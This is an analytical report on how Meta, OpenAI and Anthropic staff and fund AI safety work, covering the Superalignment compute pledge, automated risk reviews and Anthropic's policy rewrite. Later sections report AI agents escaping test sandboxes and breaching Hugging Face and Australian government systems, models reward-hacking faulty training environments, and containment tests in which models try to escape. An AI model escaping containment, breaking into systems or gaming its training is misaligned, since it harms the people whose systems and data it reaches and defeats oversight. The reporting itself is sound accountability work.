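Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in early February 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. The framework classes a model as high or critical risk according to how much it would help someone carry out a threat scenario. In version 1.1, Meta introduces its discussion of governance as an overview of "the processes we follow when developing and releasing frontier AI". It also writes that the framework builds on the "processes and expertise" behind its earlier research and products.

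A company can keep a promise to follow a process through almost any reorganisation, as long as someone carries out the steps, whether that is forty specialists or a few managers with other jobs. The sentence about the Responsible AI Team went out of date in three weeks because it named a specific team, which then closed. The framework may well bind Meta more tightly on dangerous models than its 2023 policy did, but readers cannot tell from this wording whether the expertise it mentions had grown or shrunk since the two central teams closed.

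In May 2025 Meta divided its AI organisation into smaller teams, including one called AGI Foundations. FAIR stayed separate, except for a team working on multimedia. The company cut no jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). A Meta executive named Cox said in a memo that the aim was to give each team more ownership and minimise dependencies between them. By then, anyone from the 2022 Responsible AI team who still worked on Meta's AI products would have been through three reorganisations in three years. Outsiders can no longer follow these people through published job moves.

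Fortune (2025) reported that Meta hoped to cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit in October 2025, even though it had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI, wrote in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would carry more responsibility.

Meta planned a smaller AI unit, but Fortune's account does not show how many of the 600 worked on safety, and possibly none did. Wang's reasoning matters more here than the total, because safety reviews are among the conversations that slow decisions. If a company treats such conversations as a drawback, an embedded specialist may find it harder to insist on a review. But Wang did not single out safety reviews, and any large organisation has many meetings it could drop without harm.

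### Risk reviews by software

Under both teams, other people at Meta carried out the formal checks before a launch, assessing whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Until 2025, humans did almost all of this work. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), citing internal company documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. An AI system would give most of the approvals for important algorithm updates, new safety features, and changes to how people could share content.

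Under the new procedure, the product team first fills in a questionnaire about its product. The AI system then usually gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet before release, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*. Because the system works from the team's own description, it may miss a danger that the team has not noticed but a human reviewer might have asked about. Current and former employees similarly warned NPR that AI could miss serious risks that people would have found.

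Meta replied that it would still use "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues" and would automate only "low-risk decisions". According to TipRanks, it described the change as a way to streamline decisions and pointed to the billions of dollars it had invested in privacy. The Decoder reported in *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks* that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process.

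The documents' 90 per cent figure and the "low-risk" description in Meta's reply can both be right if about nine in ten of its assessments concern low-risk changes, which is plausible because Meta constantly makes small adjustments to its apps. A harder question is who decides which changes are low-risk. TipRanks reported that NPR's documents included AI safety and risks to young people among the areas that Meta might automate. Many changes in those areas are probably trivial too, but an unusual one can be mistaken for trivial when it is assessed from a form.

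Meta had been moving in this direction for years. In 2021 Facebook wrote that it would replace some human processes with automated ones to enforce its privacy decisions more consistently. By 2025 software was also starting to make those decisions.

In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that the company had expanded its privacy review into a Risk Review programme that also covers safety and security. In most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy, oversee the system and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. He wrote that the programme strengthened human judgement rather than replacing it, and that the goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

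Protti's version gives people a larger role than NPR's did. Whether they decide what launches depends on how the double-checking works. If an expert confirms each result before launch, a person still approves every product, but the process is faster. If experts check a sample afterwards, the software approves most products and the experts measure how often it is wrong. Protti did not say which Meta does, or who can overrule the system when a product team disputes a requirement.

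Protti's only figure for volume is that Meta carries out "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year, which means at least 20,000. If software handled 90 per cent of them, people would have at least 2,000 left, or eight every working day. That is close to the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases that Microsoft's experts saw in a year, although the two companies count different things. A fairly small staff could examine eight cases a day carefully, but one that had shrunk too far could not. Protti did not say how many reviewers Meta has, so this rough estimate supports neither Meta nor its critics.

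The record of the automation therefore doesn't show whether Meta has fewer safety staff. The 90 per cent figure is a share of assessments, and Meta could have used the time saved to cut reviewers or to give them longer on difficult cases. The automation is much better evidence of a change in who makes decisions. Before 2025 a person normally decided which conditions a product had to meet, and Meta has described a system in which that is no longer the default.

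Meta later had difficulty replacing staff with AI elsewhere in the company. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60 per cent, under a plan called Project OT. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. The plan was about company staffing in general, and software can check a questionnaire against a list of rules more easily than it can do most office jobs. Still, the plan's outcome is a reason to want evidence that the review software works before accepting it as a substitute for reviewers.

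Meta has published some evidence of that kind for content moderation, which is trust and safety work, not AI model testing. Employees told *The Guardian* that AI had replaced colleagues and left "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff, according to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). They said the software struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get wrong decisions reversed. Meta denied that its moderation was failing and said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating posts, and found 10 per cent more actual violations.

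If the employees are right, the number of moderators has fallen sharply in at least some teams, and Meta did not dispute those numbers in the reply Dupré quoted. It argued instead that fewer people can now produce better results, and results are a fair standard for safety staff in general. But Meta's performance figures come from its own tests and are averages. A system could beat human moderators overall and still do much worse than they did in a language that few of its engineers speak.

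## OpenAI's safety teams and its promise of computing power

Microsoft, Google and Meta mostly described their safety work by counting people, reviews or tests, but OpenAI's best-known safety promise was about computing power. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Researchers in this field test their ideas by training and running large models, so even a well-staffed team can do little with few chips. The team that was meant to use this computing power lasted less than a year.

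### The promise of July 2023

On 5 July 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intentions), published *Introducing Superalignment*. It announced the four-year effort that OpenAI later described to the UK government. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check their methods, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected the misalignment. This work needs many chips, which probably explains why they gave a figure for computing power but not for staff.

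OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. In the opening lines of its announcement, it introduced a new team and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it spread the same 20 per cent over the next four years and dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Outsiders interpreted the promise differently. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* and the South China Morning Post both described a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, but only the Post mentioned the four years. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, without limiting this to what the company had secured by then.

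These readings give very different amounts. Suppose a company had 1,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled its stock every year, running 1,000 chips in the first year and 8,000 in the fourth. It would use 15,000 chip-years in total, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of "20%" | Chip-years for safety | Share of everything the company ran |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the July 2023 chips in each of four years | 200 | 1.3% |
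| 20% of the July 2023 chips in each of four years | 800 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all chips in each of four years | 3,000 | 20% |

The largest amount is fifteen times the smallest. The first two readings fit the words "secured to date" best, and under both, the promised computing power becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grows.

The team did not know which reading applied. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with its work who said there were never clear metrics. The promise could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The last option would take up a small share of a growing company's computing power. In the example, all 200 chip-years would use only 2.5 per cent of the chips running in the fourth year.

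It is also unclear whose work counts towards the 20 per cent. Sutskever and Leike called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". They described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. On that wording, a researcher elsewhere in OpenAI who worked on superintelligence could use the promised computing power, but an engineer improving ChatGPT's content filters could not.

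OpenAI could have made the promise possible to check by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and reporting each year how much of it went to this research. As far as the public record goes, it did neither. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most literal reading the company still has time to keep the promise.

### The end of the Superalignment team

By May 2024 the team's position inside the company had weakened. As a board member, Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. After the staff rebelled and Altman returned, Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he did not come back to work and had no part in running the team after that.

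Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the work into its broader research.

Leike gave his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OODA Loop quoted him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point".

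A few days later Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share, citing six anonymous people familiar with the team. They said each team had a regular allocation of chips, which managers reassessed every quarter, and could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Superalignment's allocation was far below the promised share, they said, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

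All six sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they explained the shortage differently. Five said it had worsened after the fight over Altman's job, when the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its chips. The sixth said the problem had existed from the start.

The New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That would clearly breach the promise if it meant 20 per cent for the team each year, but 1 or 2 per cent in the first year would be compatible with it if OpenAI could provide most of the computing power in the fourth. The team's members evidently had not expected such a delay, since several resigned partly over the refusals.

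Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him, wrote that each new model would need more safety work than the last, and argued for learning about safety mainly by testing models under development. This strategy is defensible and many researchers share it, but it differs from Sutskever and Leike's announced plan to prepare for systems that did not yet exist. As Kahn described it, the reply gave no figure for computing power.

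The reassignment fits the pattern at Google and Meta, where most members of a closed team moved to other groups. But the 25 researchers also lost a manager who could bid for chips for their team every quarter, which a headcount would not show. In other groups, they depend on managers who also need chips for other projects.

### What former staff could say

For years, people who left OpenAI risked losing money if they criticised it. Kahn described separation agreements with a strict non-disparagement clause, under which the company could take back vested equity (shares employees had already earned) if they criticised it in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees who refused to sign would lose the equity too. Because OpenAI's shares were rising quickly, this could mean giving up most of a person's wealth.

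Vox reported the terms of OpenAI's exit paperwork in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team closed. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI was changing the paperwork and that worried former employees could come to him directly. He also said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and nobody in these accounts contradicted him. But a clause can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it, and this one probably worked best on people with the most shares, who tend to be senior.

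Because of these agreements, few complaints from former safety staff before May 2024 would be weak evidence that they had been content. Kahn's sources also asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or equity, so OpenAI was partly responsible for the secrecy that makes their account harder to check.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. That August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported his estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

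Earlier reporting allows a rough check of Kokotajlo's figure of nearly half. In May, Kahn counted Sutskever, Leike and at least six other safety researchers among the departures, and about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team. If those 33 people made up the whole group, 24 per cent had left, and about eight more would have had to leave by August to reach nearly half. That is possible given that summer's resignations, but the result depends heavily on who counts as AGI safety staff. Some of the six had worked on other teams, whose remaining members are not included in the 33, and a larger group would need still more departures. Kokotajlo knew these people personally, so he was well placed to count them, but he had also left in protest. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing its own figure.

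### The senators' letter and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about the company's safety and employment practices. The letter followed employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). The senators asked twelve questions and set a deadline of 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

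The senators first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. OpenAI could therefore answer yes without giving a percentage. The question also left out that the pledge covered computing power "secured to date", ran over four years and was for work on superintelligence.

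They did not ask how many safety staff OpenAI had, what happened to the 25 researchers, or who would take over the closed team's work. The closest they came was to ask about bringing independent experts into testing and governance, and to request documents on how OpenAI would meet its White House commitments, which included empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI could answer both requests without mentioning Superalignment.

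Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, nearly two weeks early. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing resources "we had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period", and was still upholding the commitment. He added that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team.

Part of this is consistent with the 2023 announcement, which expected many teams to contribute. Kwon was also right to restore the word "secured", though he did not explain to the senators that this made the commitment much smaller than the one they had described. The change of purpose is harder to defend. Sutskever and Leike had promised computing power for aligning superintelligence and had said that the safety of current products was separate work, but "AI safety" includes both. OpenAI could meet the new version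 with little or no extra research on aligning superintelligence if it counts the computing it uses to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, work it would have to do anyway to sell the product.

Kwon gave no figure for the first year. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, and he had answered yes. In a footnote, they cited Fortune's story, published two months before their letter, but they did not ask about its six sources' central claim, that executives had refused the team's requests.

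He was more forthcoming about non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI would not enforce them against current or former employees unless they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The exception matters because people who negotiate a mutual agreement, in which the company also promises not to criticise them, are more likely to be senior, and the leaders of a safety team know the most about why it failed.

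The senators had also asked OpenAI to drop other terms that could punish critics, such as barring them from tender offers, in which employees of a private company can sell their stock to investors. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That does not answer the question, because shares that a former employee owns but cannot sell are worth little to them in practice. He also did not answer the senators' question about whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity.

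Senator Chuck Grassley followed on 1 August with a letter about restrictive agreements and the right of staff to take concerns to federal authorities. The letter cited newspaper reports in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety testing of its GPT-4o model (Office of Senator Grassley, 2024). Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman and cited the staff warnings. Members of Congress were learning about OpenAI's safety work mainly from staff, whom the agreements had tried to keep from speaking.

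### AGI Readiness and Preparedness

OpenAI closed another safety-related team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would spread the team's members among other groups. Steven Adler, who told Canadian legislators that he had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left at the end of the same year, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. His testimony suggests that it had become easier for former staff to speak.

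The Preparedness team outlasted both. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to track severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was moved to other research in July 2024, the month of the senators' letter. At the end of 2025, Altman was publicly advertising for a new head. The team's duties are written into a published policy, the Preparedness Framework. This may be one reason the team survived, since if OpenAI closed it, someone else would have to run the tests the policy requires.

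In an August 2026 letter, members of the House of Representatives wrote that OpenAI had promised to develop measurements of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. They wrote that in February 2026, nearly a year after the promise, OpenAI acknowledged that it still lacked robust measurements. That month it released a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards against misalignment that its framework prescribes, because it said the model lacked long-range autonomy. If their account is right, OpenAI relied on a conclusion about an ability it could not yet measure well. The measurements could have been late because OpenAI had too few staff or because the research problem was hard.

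Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects "or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

### Congress and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Members of Congress wrote to Altman within weeks.

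On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked for the incident's timeline, the logs, the models' safety classification and who made it, and the protocols for reporting such an incident to the leadership. They also asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk. They did not ask how many people monitored the tests, who could have stopped them, or what had become of the researchers from the closed teams. Yet several of their questions, including one about reports that OpenAI ran its evaluations on a system that nobody monitored by default, concern failures that more or better-placed staff might have prevented.

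According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI responded by pointing to material it had already made public or helped produce, such as a conference talk, a blog post and outside assessments. Casar called the response "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released the logs.

Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he sent 16 questions and asked for records of OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quoted his main charge, that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". If so, someone knew about the problem and could have stopped the tests but did not,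 which raises the question of who had the authority to decide. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the same day with questions about earlier containment failures and limits on independent investigators, according to TechSpot.

The outside assessment Hawley relied on could not settle his charge, because the investigators did not examine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI for six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators must have relied heavily on samples or software.

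OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans publicly answered the senators by mentioning an investigation, a detailed report and stronger "security and alignment practices", according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. He gave no staffing figures there and had little reason to, since the senators' published complaints were about the models' behaviour and the company's candour.

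### Kwon in Sydney

Kwon gave the most specific account of OpenAI's safety resources to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's agents had got into at least five federal and state government websites, including a data portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Altman declined to appear before the inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that Kwon began with an apology and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely.

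The timeline of the breach is a rough test of OpenAI's capacity to respond. An agent reached the Medicare data on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in August. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that partial information would have been better. By his account, OpenAI chose to wait during the last few weeks, so more staff might not have shortened that part of the delay. They might have shortened the first two months, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach.

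Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's total computing power used to improve model alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". This is the closest OpenAI has come to giving the percentage the five senators asked for in 2024, though it uses yet another measure.

| When | Share | Of what | For what |
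|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, announcement | 20% | computing power "secured to date" | aligning superintelligence |
| July 2024, senators' question | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | research on AI safety |
| July 2024, Kwon's reply | at least 20% | resources secured by July 2023 | safety work across the company |
| August 2026, monitoring | about 20% extra | the computing that OpenAI monitors | watching models as they run |
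| October 2026, Kwon in Sydney | "low double-digit percentage" | total computing power | improving model alignment |

The August 2026 figure is easily confused with the original promise. It is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it watches. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that this was not a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers, but did so under a headline saying that AI companies now devote 20 per cent of their resources to the problem.

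Kwon's October figure was for a share that had "substantially increased" to over 10 per cent, so the share had previously been well below that. OpenAI had therefore probably not been using a fifth of its total computing power for alignment since 2023, as some readers of its promise had assumed it was. But the company has grown so much that even a few per cent of its present total may well exceed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. It could therefore have fulfilled the literal promise long ago, provided that the alignment work Kwon had in mind is the kind Sutskever and Leike described.

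That proviso may not hold, because the figure may include monitoring. If half of OpenAI's computing went on activities that it monitors, and monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing they used, monitoring alone would make up about 9 per cent of the new total. Kwon spoke of improving alignment, which is different from watching for misbehaviour, but the two budgets are likely to overlap in a company recovering from a breach.

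Much of this spending is on computing. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of past incidents, and that its own models were doing much of the reading on around 7,000 chips. That is about $71 per chip per day, or $3 an hour, which is roughly the cost of renting a chip. The figure therefore appears to cover little or no human labour, and it does not show how many people read what the models flag. The $7.5 million that OpenAI has granted to the Alignment Project, an independent research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, would pay for about 15 days of the search at that rate.

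### The pause and the new reviews

OpenAI's later statements are stronger evidence of decision rights than anything it told legislators about resources. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August 2026 that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research systems. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Microsoft's case studies give no comparable example of a named product that did not reach customers.

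A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release to the public. OpenAI described in some detail what the reviewers look at but was vaguer about who decides. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and "overseen" by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kwon had cited that committee, then new, to reassure the senators in 2024. This wording leaves open whether either body has to approve a model or only sees the cases someone chooses to send it.

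OpenAI also wrote that it tests its containment by having "teams of our strongest models" try to escape. This is probably a good way to find holes, because software can make far more attempts than people can. The wording also means that readers can no longer assume "team" in an OpenAI safety document refers to staff.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed common safety standards for the industry and limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they said OpenAI had lost ground to competitors by choosing to pause, without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards. TechCrunch linked the pause to the security incidents, so the company may have had little choice. To measure progress towards the limits, Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity, a statistic that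 gauges how well a model predicts text. They published their own models' scores to start a common measure, but the scores came from OpenAI's internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

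## Anthropic's safety roles and staff

Anthropic promised a set of rules and a named official to oversee them, whereas OpenAI promised computing power. Anthropic has published few numbers on its safety staff, and its history may be one reason. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as former staff told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so a separate count of safety staff would have meant little.

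Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Even if nobody left in between, more than four in five of the 5,300 had joined in the previous 21 months.

### A named officer and a channel for complaints

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Shortly afterward, reviewers gave their highest score to the company's answer to the UK government. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to that officer, and internal procedures for safety incidents.

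A named post is easier to check than a headcount because someone either holds it or doesn't. Its value depends on details the title doesn't show, such as how much time the holder spends on it and who can overrule them. The anonymous reporting channel has a similar limit, since the person who receives complaints also works for the company.

In an early online discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, one reader suggested that an external auditor could examine Anthropic's procedure for reporting concerns and publish an opinion on it. Another asked whether an employee could take a concern to a government. Anthropic has since published the procedure, though this does not show whether anyone uses it. In March 2026 it posted an updated version that added reporting channels, let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy, and covered retaliation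 against those who report. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, had made it expensive for former staff to speak at all.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in over two years and wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions.

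The most disputed change was to Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Version 3.1 of the policy later made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it.

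The policy rewrite matters for staff because weaker rules leave them less to report through the complaints channel. Before the rewrite, an employee who thought the company was pressing ahead without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach of the policy. Afterwards, the same employee might have nothing to report if a competitor was close behind. Anthropic widened the channel at about the same time as it narrowed one of its most important uses.

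There is a case for the change because a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. If it would not really stop under those conditions, admitting this is also more honest. Anthropic's later disclosures show that it has since used its freedom to pause. But a safety team can hold managers to a duty to pause, and it cannot do so when pausing is left to their discretion.

The rewrite also created two kinds of document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company expects many of these goals to need "large company-wide efforts" by people in many departments, but does not say how many people or which teams. Risk Reports are its periodic accounts of the dangers its models pose. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules for choosing outside reviewers of these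 reports, giving them access and setting what they must cover. Such reviewers could in principle ask how many people do the work, which readers of a company's own report cannot.

### The 150 engineers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had redirected "roughly 150 product engineers" to security, reliability and privacy. This is its most specific figure for people moved to protective work. A month earlier, it had reported three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests.

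Product engineers normally build the features that customers use. Their new work was to protect the company's systems and data and to keep its services running, though reliability is at least as much a commercial aim as a safety one. Researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, which is closer to what most people mean by safety work, but Anthropic gave no number for them. Adding the 150 engineers to a count of safety researchers would therefore mix two professions.

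The move was also temporary, part of a push that began in early April, when the security team judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 had stayed for three months, they would have supplied about 38 person-years of work, whereas a permanent transfer would supply that much every three months.

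ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were a response to the July incidents. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly described it as part of an earlier push. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic introduced its post as an account of changes "over the past month" and mentioned the 150 well down the page, among older work.

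According to Anthropic, its security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, when necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Few companies in this field have described a protective team with this much power over other teams' work. This was a security team, though, focused on attackers and runaway agents inside Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the three July incidents happened.

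### When the reviewers fell behind

The same post gives a rare account of a safety process that needed more human review than the company could provide. Developers train models partly by setting them tasks in simulated environments and rewarding success. If an environment is faulty, a model can learn to cheat, and Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. Software flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide on each one. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

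In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged over 10 per cent of the environments then in use, and reinstated each of those only after it had been repaired and had passed a new certification. This review process has decision-making power over part of development, comparable with the Google DeepMind data team's role in approving datasets.

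Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It did not say how many reviewers there were or how many warnings each handled, so it is unclear whether they were too few, too hurried or mistaken.

Anthropic also listed smaller interventions. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. After the July incidents it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to new practices. According to The Indian Express article *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.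 These cases show that safety findings can delay work at Anthropic, but they reveal less about which employees can insist on a delay, since the company mostly wrote that "we" paused.

### Teams, vacancies and totals

*Voluntary commitments*, a public page in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, describes a Safeguards team that tests the company's usage policies with outside experts. It also points to the blogs of the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team, where Anthropic publishes research on future risks such as AI systems that do AI research. The page names the teams and describes some of their duties, which is about as much detail as Google offers.

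The published numbers on staff are easy to misread when they appear side by side.

| Figure | Date | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | July 2026 | safety and security specialists Anthropic wanted to hire |
| Roughly 150 | from April 2026, mostly over by early summer | product engineers on temporary security, reliability and privacy work |
| No number given | same period | researchers moved to safeguards and security |
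| More than 600 | reported November 2026 | all open roles |
| About 940 | end of 2024 | all employees |
| 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | all employees |

The figure of 32 comes from OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor. The specialists were to prevent people from using Claude for things like nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. Despite the word "hires" in the title, these were vacancies, and some may have been meant to replace people who had left.

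A company growing more than fivefold can recruit safety staff steadily and still end up with a smaller share of them. Suppose that one in ten Anthropic employees, or 94 people, worked on safety at the end of 2024. To keep that share, the company would have needed 530 by September 2026, a net gain of about 21 a month. The 32 vacancies would have covered about six weeks of that growth. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and Anthropic may have more or fewer safety staff than this.

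### The prospectus

Among companies founded mainly to build frontier AI models, Anthropic is the first whose share-offering document allows these claims to be tested under securities law. It submitted a confidential draft of the document, a registration statement known as an S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026. The S-1 became public on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

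Under US law, investors can sue a company over a material false statement or misleading omission in its registration statement, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and others who stand behind the document can be liable too. A voluntary safety report does not carry this liability, though investors can sue a listed company over its other public statements, usually only if they can show that it knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. The SEC does not certify that a registration statement is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

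US rules require companies to state how many people they employ, so Anthropic had to give a dated figure that it could defend in court. Its filing gave 5,300 employees. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* later relayed a Fortune estimate, dated 1 November, of more than 2,500. The rules do not specifically require a count of safety staff, and press accounts that give the 5,300 figure do not break it down by function.

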